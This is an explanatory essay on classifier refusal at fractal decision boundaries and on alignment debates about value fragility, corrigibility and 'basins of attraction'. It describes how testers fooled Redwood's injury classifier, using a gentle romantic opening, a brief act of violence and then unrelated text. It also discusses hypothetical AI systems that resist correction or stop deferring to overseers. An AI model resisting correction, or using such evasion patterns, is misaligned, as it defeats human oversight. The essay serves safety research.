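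Confidence separates easy cases from hard ones better in some models than in others. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested an educational scoring system that passes a case to a larger model when a small one has low confidence. With Claude Haiku as the small model, the system matched the larger model's accuracy at close to the small model's cost. Gemini Lite's confidence hardly varied between cases, so the system couldn't use it to select which ones to pass on.

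A verdict that changes when the standard changes may also indicate a borderline case. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) loosened the instructions for models that judge whether an AI agent's behaviour is safe. Gemini Flash changed 50% of its verdicts on ambiguous cases and 30% on clear ones. Claude Haiku changed 34% and 31%, so a changed verdict from Haiku is almost no help in identifying ambiguous cases.

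### How much to refuse when the edge is fractal

The strictest policy is to refuse every input that could be on the other side of the true edge. The share of inputs refused then falls as n^(−α/D), the same rate as the error of a nearest-neighbour classifier, where n is the number of examples, D is the number of dimensions and α is the uncertainty exponent. The table gives an example in two dimensions for a classifier that initially refuses 10% of inputs.

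| True edge | α | Refused with 100 times the data | Refused with 10,000 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Koch curve | 0.74 | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Newton's basins for z³ = 1 | 0.57 | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Pendulum above three magnets | 0.05 | 8.9% | 7.9% |

A fractal edge alone therefore doesn't force a classifier to refuse most inputs. For Newton's basins, a classifier needs more data than it would for a smooth edge to reach the same coverage, but the share of inputs it refuses still shrinks steadily as data is added. For the Duffing oscillator, a classifier that refused every starting point with a neighbour that had a different destination would answer only about 4% of the grid that Wagemakers and colleagues studied. In a riddled basin, the same classifier would refuse every input, however much data it had.

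Chow's rule can let a classifier answer more often if some errors are acceptable. Suppose that every small box in a riddled basin is split 14% to 86%, as in the example from Daza and colleagues, so choosing the local majority is right 86% of the time. If an error is five times as bad as a refusal, the classifier should answer wherever it has at least an 80% chance of being right, which is everywhere. If an error is ten times as bad, the threshold rises to 90% and the classifier should refuse everywhere. More data wouldn't change either decision, because even the smallest boxes have the same split.

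The number of labels at the edge also affects how many errors a classifier avoids by refusing to answer. Where two labels are evenly mixed, half of all guesses are wrong, so two refusals prevent one error on average. At a Wada edge with ten evenly mixed labels, nine-tenths of guesses are wrong, so ten refusals prevent nine errors.

These figures depend on the classifier recognising the uncertain zone. Shena and colleagues treated probabilities between 0.25 and 0.75 as undecided, and for the Lorenz system this band largely coincided with the fractal zones, where examples with both labels lie close together. A small patch of one basin deep inside another may contain no examples at all, so a network can assign a high probability to the wrong label there. The figures also depend on inputs arriving at random. If someone picks inputs close to the edge, the share that the classifier refuses to label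 can approach 100%, even when the edge is smooth.

When a classifier declines to label a starting point in a basin-of-attraction problem, a program can find the label by running the process from that point with more digits of precision, unless the point is extremely close to the edge. The only drawback is the extra computing time. If the classifier declines to label a borderline photograph, people have to decide, and they may disagree.

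## Basins of attraction as an analogy for AI values

People also disagree about which actions and outcomes are acceptable, and this matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Writers on alignment use edges and basins to describe two ideas that are easy to confuse. In the first, acceptable behaviour is a region in the space of possible actions or outcomes, and a network has to learn its edge. In the second, each point is a whole AI system, and a system that starts out roughly right helps people improve it, so it moves towards a good state. If systems do improve this way, small initial errors are tolerable, but if only the learned edge matters, such errors remain until someone finds them.

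### How fragile human values are

In 2009 Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile. He wrote that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless goals that match human morals in detail steer it. For example, a powerful AI system whose goals left out variety might repeat one pleasant experience forever.

The researcher Katja Grace doubted that small errors in an AI system's values would be so harmful. In the standard examples of such harm, a whole component of human values is missing, such as consciousness. Grace compared this to leaving the nostrils out of a description of a face. A network trained on photographs of faces doesn't leave out the nostrils, so a network trained on examples of human flourishing might also get the main features right. Grace added that small errors matter less if no AI system takes over suddenly. People could then keep correcting the systems they use,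 and the result would depend on whether corrections come faster than AI systems gain influence.

In a later discussion of Grace's essay, a commenter suggested a toy model of when a small error is harmless. Suppose a slightly wrong goal leads to a state of the world that differs from the best one by d_i in direction i. Close to the best state, the loss of value is about

½ Σ λ_i d_i²,

where λ_i measures how sharply value falls in that direction. If λ is 0.01, a deviation of 1 costs 0.005. If λ is 100, the same deviation costs 50. Values can therefore be robust to some errors and fragile to others. The same commenter objected that "small" has no agreed meaning here, because distances in a network's internal representation need not match the differences that matter to people.

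### The argument from faces

Image generators seem to support Grace's argument, since they produce convincing faces with nothing important missing. Critics reply that a generator draws typical faces, while an AI system that chooses plans by a learned measure of value looks for the plan with the highest score. The fair comparison would be the image that a face detector rates as most face-like. Similar tests on image classifiers have had poor results. When Salvatore and colleagues produced images by raising an ordinary network's confidence, the images still looked like noise.

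Searching for high-scoring plans can turn rare errors into common ones. Suppose one plan in 100 million is terrible but scores above 0.9999, while only one in 10 billion is good and scores that high. Someone who picks plans at random will almost never pick one of those terrible plans, but 99% of the plans that score above 0.9999 are terrible.

How much harm a search for high-scoring plans does depends on how common large scoring errors are. If the plans' true values and scoring errors follow independent bell curves of equal width, then on average half of a high score's margin above the mean is real. The best-scoring of a million plans looks about 6.9 standard deviations better than average and is really about 3.4 better, so a stronger search still finds better plans. If large errors are much more common than in a bell curve, the highest scores may be almost entirely error.

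Defenders of the comparison with faces answer that a planner could work like a generator and choose good plans from plausible ones. Critics accept that staying close to familiar plans reduces errors, but object that it also rules out unusual plans, which a very good future would probably require.

### Simple shapes or strange ones

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares renewed the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One writer who agreed with its warning explained the problem with two drawings. A teal shape stands for the training examples and tests, and a black shape stands for the AI system that training produces. Many black shapes pass the tests equally well, and most of them are not what the developers intended.

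Davis, who had earlier written about adversarial examples, objected that counting possible solutions ignores which ones training favours. Networks tend to learn simple functions, and many settings of the weights compute nearly the same function, so a large number of possible solutions doesn't make the result unpredictable. Davis thought the hard part was choosing data whose simplest explanation is the behaviour people want. One reply was that developers can't see every regularity in their data, so the simplest function that fits could still seem strange to them. Davis agreed that nobody knows how to choose such data for a superintelligence, but maintained that the argument was bad even though its conclusion was true.

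The book suggests that a powerful system's preferences might come out differently if developers trained it twice, while Davis cites evidence that separate runs reach closely related solutions. The experiments on small networks by Ly and Gong and by Somepalli and colleagues give each side some support on this point. Separate runs mostly agreed on test images but disagreed more on blends of photographs, which matters because a powerful search may well lead to inputs unlike the training examples.

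### Redwood's injury classifier

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to train a classifier that would almost never make a serious error. The researchers used a language model with 304 million weights. Given a three-sentence excerpt from a story and a possible next sentence, the classifier had to reject the next sentence if it introduced a physical injury.

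Ziegler and colleagues started with 166,210 labelled examples. Contractors then looked for injuries that the classifier missed, and GPT-3 paraphrased what they found. In a last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. Ziegler and colleagues replaced 18,910 of the original examples with labelled examples from these attacks and trained the classifier again.

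The final classifier also used a very strict threshold, rejecting any sentence to which it gave more than a 0.18% chance of describing an injury. This excluded about a quarter of the harmless sentences, but human raters found the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones.

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
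| Harmless sentences rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time to find an error with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find an error without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Adversarial training doubled the work an attacker had to do, but this test could not detect any change in the rate of ordinary errors. Two misses in 2,447 is a rate of 0.08%, and the true rate could plausibly be from 0.01% to 0.3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, Redwood would have needed about 3 million injurious passages without a single miss. Only 2.4% of the random passages contained injuries, so people would have had to label more than 120 million passages to find that many.

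Daniel Ziegler later wrote, in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), that the project "fell well short" of its target. A colleague spent about 40 minutes producing a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* describes a pattern that worked several times: a gentle, romantic opening, a very brief act of violence, and then text from an unrelated genre, such as advertising.

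Exploding eyes are clearly an injury, so a complicated true edge can't explain this error. The learned edge was in the wrong place and put some obvious injuries on the harmless side. Redwood's instructions made such errors harder to find. Contractors had to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so most of them wrote passages that barely counted as injurious.

The network may also have been too small. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it labelled more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted passages harmless, although most described injuries. Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to do much better, but thought the basic problem would remain as long as models failed to understand many things that people understand.

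### A basin around corrigibility

Christiano proposed Redwood's project, and his case for self-correction partly depends on methods of this kind. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) argued that developers don't have to get an AI system's goals exactly right. In his broad sense, a system is corrigible if it helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control.

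An ordinary agent with slightly wrong goals would build successors that share those goals, so the error would persist or grow. A corrigible agent would try to build successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even if it knew those preferences only roughly, it would know that the overseer wants a better approximation. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam.

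A simple model makes the claim more precise. Let e be the error in one version's goals. Suppose each round of revision leaves a share k of that error and adds a new error d:

e → ke + d.

If k is below 1, the error settles at d/(1 − k). With k = 0.5 and d = 0.01, it settles at 0.02, whatever its initial size. If k is above 1, the error keeps growing. Christiano gives a reason to expect k to be below 1 for systems that are already corrigible enough, but concedes that some seemingly small changes to a mind would take it out of the basin. The basin also depends on a learned boundary, because the system must reliably predict its overseer's wishes on unusual inputs. Christiano sets this problem aside and suggests adversarial training as the most plausible remedy.

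Critics worry about changes that a system wouldn't want to reverse. One critic imagined a system that comes to care about its supervisor's best friend and resolves to disobey any future order to harm that friend, so it would resist correction on this point. There may be many such changes. If ten independent kinds of drift each have a 10% chance of escaping correction, the chance that at least one escapes is 65%. Defenders reply that the ten risks would not be independent, because one general wish to stay corrigible would work against every kind of drift.

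Max Harms has proposed making corrigibility an AI system's only goal, because any other goal could give it a reason to resist correction. In an interview about the proposal, he said that essentially no one had tested it with benchmarks or training runs.

### A basin around human values

The overseer can be wrong as well. In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, Wei Dai (2022) pointed out that people may neglect important moral concerns, refuse to hear arguments against their beliefs or make innocent mistakes in unfamiliar situations. A corrigible system would help them anyway. For the outcome to be good, people and AI systems together must also move towards the values people would hold if they weren't mistaken, assuming such values exist.

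That would require a basin around human values as well as the one around corrigibility. But if the basin around human values exists, a system that tries to learn those values directly could also start with errors and converge, so the argument is no longer a reason to prefer corrigibility. Wei Dai asks whether such a basin exists, how anyone could find out, and how sure developers need to be before they rely on it.

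One respondent guessed that the basin is wide in some directions and very narrow in others, so developers would need to be careful in the narrow ones. Another doubted that the basin leads to a single destination. People correct the AI system, but the system also shapes the society in which later generations form their opinions. A series of steps, each acceptable to the people of the time, could lead to several stable outcomes, including some that people today would reject with good reason.

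### Testing a ship on a lake

In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Jeremy Gillen (2025) sees the supposed basin as ordinary trial-and-error engineering. Developers test a system, find a flaw, fix it and test again. Gillen expects this process to remove the flaws that tests reveal and then stop helping while the most serious flaws remain.

He compares an AI system to a new kind of cargo ship that its builders can test only on a lake. The tests reveal leaks, but the builders need a theory of waves and wear to know whether the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of use. For an AI system, the equivalent of that storm comes after it has helped run large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own goals. Training against a visible fault can also hide the fault without removing its cause.

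Seth Herd, who had discussed the argument with Gillen, largely agreed, but thought that systems of roughly human ability could give useful help before such changes occur. Another commenter asked why a system couldn't report a problem when the problem was only beginning to affect its goals. Gillen accepted that this could happen with gradual changes, but expected most changes to be quick, because a system that examines a habit and rejects it can drop it at once. Others answered that people often take a long time to change a habit and tend to lose religious faith in stages.

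Roger Dearnaley argued that a system uncertain about what people want will keep learning from their corrections, and can do more of the work itself as it becomes more capable. Gillen replied that after enough learning, such a system would stop deferring to people, which would defeat the purpose of corrigibility.

Gillen concludes that the trial-and-error approach is almost certain to fail. He reached this estimate by imagining in detail designs that would pass every available test and later go wrong. He acknowledges that deliberately searching for failures could exaggerate the risk.

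### What the analogy would need

The proposed basins have rough counterparts to the state, the repeated step and the attractor of Newton's method.

| | Newton's method | Corrigibility | Human values |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | A complex number | An AI system, including its goals | People and AI systems together |
| Repeated step | A fixed formula | Building or retraining the next version | People and AI systems influencing each other |
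| Attractor | A root | A fully corrigible system | The values people would hold without mistakes |
| Test of success | Put the number into the equation | None agreed | None agreed |

The analogy is weakest at the repeated step. Newton's method applies the same formula each time, but each round of AI development involves different methods, data and people, and usually a more capable system. From the same state, errors may shrink under one year's methods and grow under the next year's. Even a fixed method of correction can fail to reach a solution, as Newton's method does when it falls into a loop.

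But if the step is regular enough for a basin to exist, a fractal edge would make no difference to a system deep inside a solid part of the basin, just as starting points close to 1 reach 1 however intricate the braids are elsewhere. The fractal edge would matter if developers could only get a system somewhere near it, because more precise aim would remove fewer of the uncertain cases than it would with a smooth edge. faul_sname's example of Newton's basins shows that such edges are possible, but gives no reason to expect one here.

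In a riddled basin, some risk of ending up outside the intended state would remain however precisely the starting point was set. As in Ly and Gong's two-neuron network, an AI system whose errors usually shrink could in principle still leave a corrigible state through an unlucky run of revisions. However, riddled basins need special conditions, and nobody has shown that AI development meets them.

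A system can also leave a solid basin with a smooth edge if development keeps introducing new errors. If each round has a 1% chance of an error too large to correct, the chance of at least one such error over 100 rounds is about 63%. Whether a basin is broad enough therefore depends on the size of developers' errors and the number of rounds.

Christiano's optimism depends on errors shrinking from one version to the next, and Gillen's pessimism depends on how many harmful flaws survive every test. Nobody has measured either. Researchers could start by planting a known defect in a model, letting the model help prepare its successor's training data, and checking over several generations whether the defect shrinks. This would estimate k for defects they already know how to detect, but not for the flaws that worry Gillen most, which appear only after a system has changed far beyond the conditions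 of the test.
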